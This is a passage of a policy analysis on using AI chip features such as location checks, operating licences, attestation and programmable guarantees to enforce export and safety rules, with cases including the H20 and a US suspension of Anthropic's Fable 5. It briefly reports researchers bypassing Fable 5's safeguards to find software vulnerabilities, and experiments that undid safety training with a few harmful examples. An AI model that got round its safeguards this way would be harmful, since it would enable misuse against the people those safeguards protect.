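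If the server is in Singapore, the 1,000 km circle includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, so the test can't show which country the chip is in. But it does show that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is almost 2,000 km away at its nearest point, and that is what an American export official most wants to know. With a server in Hanoi, the same reply time wouldn't rule out mainland China, because Guangzhou is about 800 km away. The official would need a reply within about 1 millisecond, which would put the chip within 100 km of Hanoi and on the Vietnamese side of the border.

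A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. A 40-millisecond round trip could come from a chip 4,000 km away or from one next door on a congested network. To find out which, the official would have to ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It can't reliably tell neighbouring data centers apart or show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and the signal would look the same in both cases.

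Location verification is already in commercial use. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data center operators monitor their chips. It estimates each chip's location from the signal delay to Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on this timing method, concluded that it would be harder to falsify than GPS and precise enough for export controls, and that software alone could provide it fairly cheaply.

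Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia gave no start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide from all makers. Nvidia says the tool only observes and can't switch chips off, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

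### Signals or inspectors?

By one estimate, smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. Three CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, studied which methods would help officials find diverted chips, and Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

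The researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or signal timing. They judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability matters because chips can be moved after a check. In a smuggling case described by CNAS, 2,400 chips were held in a Malaysian data center before going on to China, so a single check in Malaysia would have found nothing wrong.

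Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of both methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. Signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

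That is a strong result for signal timing, since it didn't depend on one set of assumptions about costs or smuggling. But it comes from a simulation, and nobody has run both methods side by side on exported chips at scale. Feldgoise also says timing has serious limitations and recommends keeping inspections as a follow-up. The study measured success in diverted chips, so it doesn't show that signals are a cheaper way to check anything else, such as how carefully a data center's customers test their models.

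### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would cover chips in the main export-control categories for advanced AI hardware (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

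Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law passes. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so Commerce could carry out the law without requiring any new function on a chip.

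Commerce would also have a year to write a rule on reporting. The rule would require BIS to be told about signs of tampering, and about any mechanism that still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This suits the timing method well, because a late reply is a failure to confirm.

Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to decide whether to require them. If the act became law this month, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger mechanisms might arrive as late as December 2030. The 2025 version of the act allowed only 180 days for the basic checks and obliged Commerce to require suitable stronger mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger who wants much faster action, also objects that "periodic" audits need not come at short notice, the way some nuclear inspections do.

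The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not voted on the defence bill, and leaders expected to release its text within days.

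The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the act who once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm this.

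Foster's account is plausible, because Nvidia has since announced its own tracking requirement. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, says working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. It objects to the trade associations' demand for proof at "global deployment scale", because companies can produce that proof only by deploying the technology. The industry has a better case on older chips. Voltgrid News reports that the signed self-reporting behind Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H200s that Washington has allowed into China.

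None of this would make a buyer's AI models safer, because a chip in an approved data center passes the act's test whatever model it is training.

### Licences that expire

A regulator could have much more influence over a buyer's conduct if it could stop the chip from working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes doing this with an operating licence, similar to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

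The chip would contain a security module, a small protected circuit that controls whether the rest of the chip can run. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for that one chip. The module would check the signature and let the chip work until the licence expired. The owner would then have to request a new licence, which the issuer could refuse if, for example, the chip had been moved to a country where it wasn't allowed.

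A licence could end on a set date or after a set amount of work. Supporters of the second version call it offline licensing. The module counts the chip's operations and slows or stops the chip when it has used up its allowance. An H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so a licence for 10²¹ operations would last a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full speed.

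Some companies can already switch off certain features of their chips remotely, and CNAS thought a firmware update could add an early form of licence to AI chips. A secure licence that decides whether an AI chip runs at all exists only as a design. The extra circuitry need not be large. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to spread 10,000 security blocks across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

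In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. TrendForce described blocking startup as technically harder than tracking. The Chip Security Act's first deadline covers only checks for diversion, and Foster says he will introduce a separate bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

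An operating licence is the most direct way for a chip to enforce a safety requirement. CNAS suggests that the issuer could deny renewal to a user who refuses to take part in legally required verification. If a country's law required model testing, a regulator could renew a developer's licences only after seeing the results. Officials would still have to judge the tests, since the chip would only impose the penalty.

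### Signed reports of what a chip has run

Remote attestation lets someone far away check a claim about a chip by using a signed report. When the chip starts, a protected part of it calculates a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that identifies the chip as genuine. A regulator or customer can then verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version. NVIDIA sells this kind of attestation as a way to confirm that a chip's software is intact.

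A report on what the chip has been computing is much harder to produce. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use, power consumption and traffic with other chips. Nvidia's engineers designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for rules that an owner might want to break.

CNAS proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the chip whose contents the owner can't secretly change. A developer could use this environment to prove how much compute a training run took, or which data it used, without handing over the model or the data. Ansari rates measuring compute on the chip as needing research, and cites a survey that found no working prototypes. Proving what happened in a whole training run is among the least mature functions on his list.

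Even the simpler kind of report could help with safety because it can identify which software is loaded. If a law required data centers to run a particular monitoring program, attestation could show that the approved version was loaded.

### Limits on linking chips

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. CNAS describes a limit on how many chips could exchange data at high speed. Each chip would run as fast as before, but it would be hard to combine many chips for one large training run.

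A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take one H200 chip 10 billion seconds at full speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish it in about 12 days. If the limit allowed only 256 chips to work together, the run would take about 15 months. The buyer could still use its other 9,744 chips for separate small jobs, such as answering customers' questions.

So far, the adjustable version is only a design. Chipmakers know how to build a slower connection, and Nvidia has sold slower chips to meet export limits, but CNAS has in mind a limit that the exporter could update after the sale. Updates would be necessary because a limit that prevents the training of a dangerous model this year might allow it in two years. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and new methods of training across scattered chips among the main threats to controls based on compute.

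The idea is still popular with people who draft AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which five restrict connections between chips and three include offline licensing.

### Programmable guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would let governments change the rules a chip enforces without changing the chip. It would add a second processor, the "guarantee processor", inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out, check them against the rules, and block work that violated them. It could also sign statements about what the chip had done or would be able to do.

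For example, a rule might stop a group of chips after 10²⁴ operations on one training run until an approved evaluator signed a permit to continue. A later update could change the limit or the list of approved evaluators for chips already installed abroad.

FlexHEG is a design with no full working version. Ansari notes that concentrating control in one processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

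*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival countries could trust such a device. A government would have good reason to fear a hidden weakness in a processor that another government controlled, just as many people feared one in the Clipper chip. One solution is to have experts from several countries review an open design together. Another is to put two guarantee processors in the device, one from each bloc, and lock it if their outputs differ.

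Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Their plan also needs an international body to keep a register of chips and data centers. This is closer to the IAEA's role in nuclear power, and very different from a supplier adding a function to its own exports.

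### How much protection would the chips need?

CNAS warns that companies don't usually design the security features in commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced opponent with physical access to the hardware. This matters less when the owner is a cloud company that wants to keep its licence, and so has little reason to tamper with its chips, than when it is a government that has decided to break an agreement and has the money to try.

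A tamper-proof chip would resist all interference, which is very difficult to achieve. A tamper-evident chip would instead show permanent signs of tampering, which is enough if inspectors can visit from time to time. Ansari recommends the tamper-evident standard and compares it to IAEA safeguards, which also aim to make cheating visible. On-chip functions would therefore reduce the number of inspection visits but not eliminate them. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification inside the chip.

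Enforcement would also take years to set up. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions, and Ansari cites an estimate that these would need four more years to spread widely enough. If companies started in earnest now, this would take until some time between 2032 and 2034. AI progress may speed up development, but companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and buyers would have to replace the old ones. Meanwhile, most of the 20.2 million chips already in use would keep running without the new functions.

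### Which safety requirements can a chip measure?

A chip does arithmetic on numbers. It can count operations, record which other chips it exchanged data with, and identify the software loaded on it. But whether an AI model is dangerous depends on what the numbers mean, and the chip has no information about that.

| Requirement | What on-chip functions could show | What people or other software must decide |
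|---|---|---|
| Keep chips out of a forbidden country | The chip's rough location | Who is using it |
| Stay below a cap on training compute | How much work a group of chips did together | Whether the cap still separates safe models from dangerous ones |
| Test a model before release | That a certain test program ran on a certain model | Whether the test was good, and what to do about the result |
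| Refuse harmful requests | That an approved filter was loaded | Which requests are harmful, and whether the filter catches them |
| Report AI incidents | Almost nothing | Whether an incident happened and whom to tell |

A cap on training compute is the best candidate for enforcement by a chip because it limits a quantity the chip could measure. Measuring compute would also support existing laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers to report their own figures and has no independent technical way to check them. A trustworthy meter in each chip could provide that check.

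The meter alone would not be enough. Suppose each of 10,000 chips reports that it has performed 10²¹ operations. The total is 10²⁵, which could be a single training run at the EU threshold or 100 runs of 10²³, each far below it. The regulator would also need signed reports showing which chips worked on the same model. It would have no figures for work done on chips without the meter.

Compute is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what the regulator cares about. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed cap becomes too loose over time. Ansari notes that the EU can update its threshold but has no formula for doing so.

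Pre-release testing is much harder to verify in hardware. When a developer checks whether a model will help someone design a weapon, the chip does the same kind of arithmetic as when the model writes a recipe. Attestation could in principle prove that a given test program ran on a model with a given fingerprint and produced a given score, which would stop a developer from inventing results. But the test might be too easy or cover the wrong danger, and the developer might release the model despite a bad score. Someone with the relevant expertise and the authority to act still has to catch these problems.

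Refusing harmful requests depends even more on judgement. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. Developers handle such cases by training the model, adding filters and reviewing accounts, and they revise these measures as they learn about new misuse. A chip could confirm that a filter was loaded, but not that the filter still worked. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a chip that doesn't check for a filter.

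The chip can still enforce a decision that someone else has made. In the FlexHEG example, training stops at 10²⁴ operations until an evaluator signs a permit, so the developer can't skip the evaluation and keep training on those chips. Whether this makes the model safer depends on the evaluator. If a ministry signs every permit on the day it arrives, the tests will change nothing, even if the hardware works perfectly. A government that wanted to export a testing requirement this way would therefore need competent evaluators in the buyer's country or would have to send its own.

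For rented compute, a regulator may not need new hardware. For billing, cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now. He also reports that software using power and network data identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. A US law requiring American cloud companies to share their usage records could cover many foreign developers years before secure meters reached their data centers. It would not cover chips that foreign buyers own, for which on-chip functions would matter most.

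## Would buyers accept safety conditions or find another supplier?

A chip that reports its location or needs a permit to run is useful only if foreign customers agree to buy it. No published deal has required a buyer of AI chips to test its models, so nobody has seen a buyer accept or refuse such a term. Better evidence exists of how governments react when they suspect that an American supplier can switch off their technology, and when Washington has done so.

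### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. A back door is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to control a device or read its data.

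*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that China's cyberspace regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, as did the official Chinese account in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The Chip Security Act had not moved in Congress since it was introduced in May 2025, but the proposal alone gave Beijing a public reason to distrust the H20.

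When China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, the company denied that its chips gave anyone "a remote way to access or control them". A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. But Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities then sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government or national security work. Later in August, Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to suspend production, according to Stratfor's *Nvidia Tells Suppliers and Contractors To Halt Production of H20 AI Chip* (2025).

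Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia still hoped to sell as much as $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if political tensions eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth. It said in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

Fear of a back door was probably only part of the reason. In September 2025 the same regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers, or holding out for better American chips.

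Chinese companies did buy the more powerful H200 after Washington allowed its sale. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by late August 2026, although American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the following quarter. That was about 2% of the revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter.

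The H200 sales suggest that Beijing can tolerate American conditions when the chip is good enough. If it were convinced that Washington was planting back doors, it would hardly have welcomed shipments that an American laboratory had sampled first. But the sales don't show that China would accept tracking, because the H200 can't produce the signed reports that Nvidia's tracking tool relies on.

Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) confirms that Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China in November 2026 and left them out of its forecast. The halt was not a Chinese refusal to buy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that it came days after Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive and just after Washington issued new export rules.

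### Washington switches off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), this was the first American export control aimed at specific AI models.

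The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the workaround as unlocking the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through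 a transparent process set out in law.

Allied governments mostly treated the order as a warning about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The British and Belgian governments also voiced concern, and a German member of the European Parliament accused Washington of treating Europe as an enemy (SBS Star, *Mythos Export Controls?*). The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and that Europe needed its own computing power.

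The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most capable models for testing, and to report serious ways around its safeguards.

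Every Fable 5 user abroad therefore got a stricter safeguard without any foreign government agreeing to it. The US government had pressured an American company, which then changed a service it ran itself. This is the clearest recent case of an American safety decision reaching foreign users through a product, but no foreign law changed and no foreign developer had to test its own models.

The case concerned models, and the biggest difference from chips is who controls the product after the sale. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled. A government that owns 10,000 Nvidia chips would keep them running after a similar order, though it might lose repairs, updates and future deliveries. Rented chips are closer to Fable 5, since the cloud company can close the account. An operating licence built into a chip would make even owned chips vulnerable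 to a remote shutoff.

Customers also had good substitutes for Fable 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order achieved little because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available with similar abilities. It predicts that controls on chips will hold better because chips are physical and few companies make them. Few companies do make them, but smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so physical goods are easier to control only in comparison with files.

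The protests are weak evidence about how allies would react to a safety condition, because Washington had not asked them to test models or report incidents. They objected to losing a service without warning, and a government with that fear could still be willing to adopt American testing methods. But a safety condition backed by a threat to cut off supply would now remind allies of Fable 5.

### Paying for independence

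Governments had begun paying for their own computing before the Fable 5 order. Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that included computing under national control on 4 June, eight days before the order, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The European Commission had also presented a package on technological sovereignty days before the cut-off. The order can't have caused either plan, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says it gave Brussels a new incentive to pursue technological sovereignty.

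Europe plans to build about €30 billion worth of very large AI data centers, called "gigafactories". Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that most of the money was still missing in late August 2026. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported that week, more than twice what the whole European plan would cost.

Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of plans and speeches but lacks the technology to stop depending on decisions made elsewhere. The spending figures support that view. A government can announce a strategy within days of a shock, but building a competitive chip industry takes much longer.

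A country can build its own data centers and still depend on foreign chips. In November 2025 Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business and HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, planned to deploy up to 150,000 AI chips, including Nvidia's. Owning a data center full of American chips protects a country from a foreign cloud company closing its account, but the country still needs the United States for the next generation of chips. Such projects can increase American sales while making it harder for Washington to see how customers use the hardware.

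After the order, the Canadian AI company Cohere promoted its models as an alternative, The Logic reported. But models are much easier to replace than chips. A customer can switch models in days if the software allows it, while a data center owner has to wait for new hardware and adapt its programs to run on it.

### Could a buyer turn to Huawei?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. AI Frontiers gave an estimate of 805,000 units for 2025, far short of demand in China. Huawei was not exporting AI chips at the time, and the magazine thought Huawei was unlikely to start before it could satisfy Chinese customers. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, had claimed that China was already exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI's later estimates don't support his claim.

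The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data, limits how many chips Huawei can make. American export controls cover this memory, and in late 2025 industry analysts forecast that Huawei's chip output would fall in 2026 without new imports of it.

Huawei also trails in performance. According to its own published plans, it won't have a chip that could compete with Nvidia's H200 until at least the last quarter of 2027. Nvidia claimed in its 2025 earnings call that the H200's successor, Blackwell, ran one large Chinese model at a tenth of the H200's cost per unit of output. Nvidia was promoting its product, but even a much smaller gain would leave Huawei years behind.

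Huawei could become a useful alternative for a few countries without catching up with American chipmakers. Five percent of its estimated 2025 output would be about 40,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that the abandoned Diffusion Framework would have allowed most countries over three years. Beijing might decide that winning one or two important governments was worth making Chinese companies wait longer for chips. Those governments might accept slower chips if the American offer came with conditions they disliked.

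Software makes leaving Nvidia more expensive. Developers write much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, which the company has been improving for two decades. A developer that moves to Huawei has to adapt its code, find the faults that appear on the new chips and retrain its engineers. AI Frontiers describes Huawei's software as less mature and its chips as less reliable, which makes training a model slower and costlier.

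A country pays much of the cost of switching suppliers only once. After it has adapted its software to Huawei's chips, threatening to withhold Nvidia's becomes less effective because the hardest part of switching is done.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad instead of buying them for use at home. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. This probably made it easier for Beijing to discourage purchases of the H20, since China's leading AI companies could still train models on better American chips abroad. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of rental, so another Chinese refusal would now hurt those companies more, unless Huawei can make up the shortfall.

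### What lock-in secures

Supporters of chip exports widely argue that early customers will stay. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed up the aim as "Winning the AI race = market share." Nvidia makes the same case for its own business, arguing that America must win over every developer, including those in China. If a country's engineers learn CUDA and its companies build on it, each year of use makes leaving harder, and the United States keeps a relationship it can use later.

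Nvidia said in November 2025 that A100 chips it had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use, partly because of continuing software improvements. A supplier can withhold such updates after delivery, so the argument that customers will keep depending on Nvidia for years after buying its chips is fairly strong.

The argument that buyers will adopt American AI practices is much weaker, because the chips can run any model. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to AI Frontiers, many of the users running Chinese open models on American chips are Western companies. These companies can keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs, which matters to governments too.

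Suppose a health ministry buys Nvidia chips and downloads a Chinese model to answer patients' questions. Nvidia makes the sale, but the ministry has not adopted an American developer's safeguards. It adopts only the Chinese practices trained into the model, because the Chinese developer doesn't run the service and can't monitor it or update its filters. If the model starts giving dangerous advice about medicines, only the ministry can fix it.

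Even the safeguards trained into a model may not last. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The same attack worked on a closed model whose developer let customers retrain it. Hosting a model therefore protects its safeguards only if the developer also controls how customers modify it.

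American developers could carry their safety practices abroad more reliably by running the models themselves, as Dean Ball has proposed. OpenAI's program for other governments, "OpenAI for Countries", aims to combine data centers abroad with locally adapted versions of ChatGPT. A developer running its own models could update its safeguards for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could also cut off every user, so allies now have the most reason to fear the arrangement that would best spread American safeguards.

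### More chips in exchange for safeguards

The United States could make chips with safeguards easier to get, rather than threatening to cut buyers off. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes a version of this in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech). The Diffusion Framework's licence-free allowance was 1,700 H100 chips a year for each company, worth about $42.5 million. Burga would have cut this to 200 in countries where smuggling was a concern, such as Malaysia and India, but kept the higher limit for chips with certified security features.

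The exporter could earn certification if the chip had a reliable location check or, later, a feature that made it much less useful for prohibited work such as training dangerous models. Either feature would have to resist tampering or show signs of it. Manufacturers would have to prove that their features worked, because BIS lacks the staff and money to test them all. Burga would not offer the same bargain to China or Russia, whose governments have the resources to defeat the protections.

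BIS tried something similar with data in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from ordinary export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet this standard. Easier access can therefore change how suppliers build their products, but customers already wanted strong encryption because it protected them. A location check mainly protects the United States, so buyers have less reason to welcome it.

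Burga's plan would also have felt more like a penalty than a reward, because a Malaysian company would have lost the right to 1,500 ordinary chips a year and then had the chance to earn it back. Clayton and colleagues' work on threats and offers suggests offering extra chips above the current limit instead. Burga allows for schemes that loosen restrictions overall, though his own plan was meant to tighten them for less secure chips.

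These numbers lapsed with the framework, but the idea could still work with the licences that exporters now need for four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. For example, BIS could approve an order within two weeks if the chips' location was verified every month. That would be a security condition. An AI safety condition would mean offering the same fast approval to buyers that tested their models and shared the results.

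Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the needs of poorer countries. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand towards smugglers, informal channels and providers outside Western rules. He says subsidised, monitored cloud services would keep more of that activity where someone could audit it. For the longer term, he favours chips that can prove what software they are running, with an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee the system.

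Poorer countries have few alternatives today. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of those AI chip regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A subsidy would therefore give many governments something they can't easily get now, so the country offering it could ask for safeguards in return.

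A modest program would be affordable. At Burga's price of about $25,000 a chip, supplying 1,000 chips to each of 20 countries would cost $500 million, before buildings and electricity, compared with $2.3 billion for Canada's strategy.

Smuggling cases show that some buyers evade restrictions, and Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows that governments offered cheap, supervised chips would stay within the program he proposes. They might use those chips for approved work and buy others for everything else. A trial in a few countries could test this before anyone built a new international agency.

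### Who holds the off-switch?

All these schemes face the objection that a control designed and operated by the supplier looks to the buyer like a foreign off-switch. Nvidia itself made this argument in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, comparing a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also called such functions a gift to hackers and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

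Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but the objection doesn't depend on its motives. Suppose chips needed a new American licence every 12 days. If Washington stopped issuing licences during a dispute, a foreign hospital system could lose the use of its chips within two weeks, even if it had followed every safety rule.

A location check is less threatening than a remote shutdown switch, since it reports where a chip is but can't stop it. Nvidia's post distinguishes switches hardwired into the chip from software that is optional and controlled by customers. But Nvidia recently made its monitoring tool compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, which weakens the claim that such software is optional. China's regulator objected to both tracking and remote shutdown in 2025, so Beijing may reject location checks too. Other buyers might accept them if they could see exactly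 what the tool sent to Nvidia.

Aarne and Petrie propose that countries design the controls jointly so that each can check them. Inspecting a finished commercial chip may not be enough, because chipmakers work quickly and don't usually plan for attacks by governments. A hidden weakness can also be hard to spot. They mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. If experts from several countries had to justify each design choice to one another, a choice with no good technical reason would stand out.

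Rival blocs could also make the sealed enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each a reason to make enclosures the other couldn't break. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the processor that enforces the rules. If one bloc designed the processor inside the other's chips, it could hide a flaw in the operating licence and use it to restrict those chips unexpectedly. They suggest using two processors instead, one from each bloc. This might also reassure smaller countries, which would only need to trust that the blocs weren't conspiring.

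The plan would take years and require rivals to cooperate, but a single supplier could adopt part of it alone. Washington could publish the design of a control function, let a buyer's experts examine it and give the buyer's regulator the power to issue permits. Brazil's regulator, for example, could issue permits for large training runs in Brazil after seeing the test results, and no American official could stop the chips.

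Washington would lose little by sharing control of the permits if it wanted Brazil to test models, because the tests need competent people in Brazil anyway. It would lose much more if it wanted to keep Chinese customers away from the chips, since Brazil might be happy to serve them. American officials have mostly asked for security conditions of this second kind, where sharing control is hardest for them to accept.
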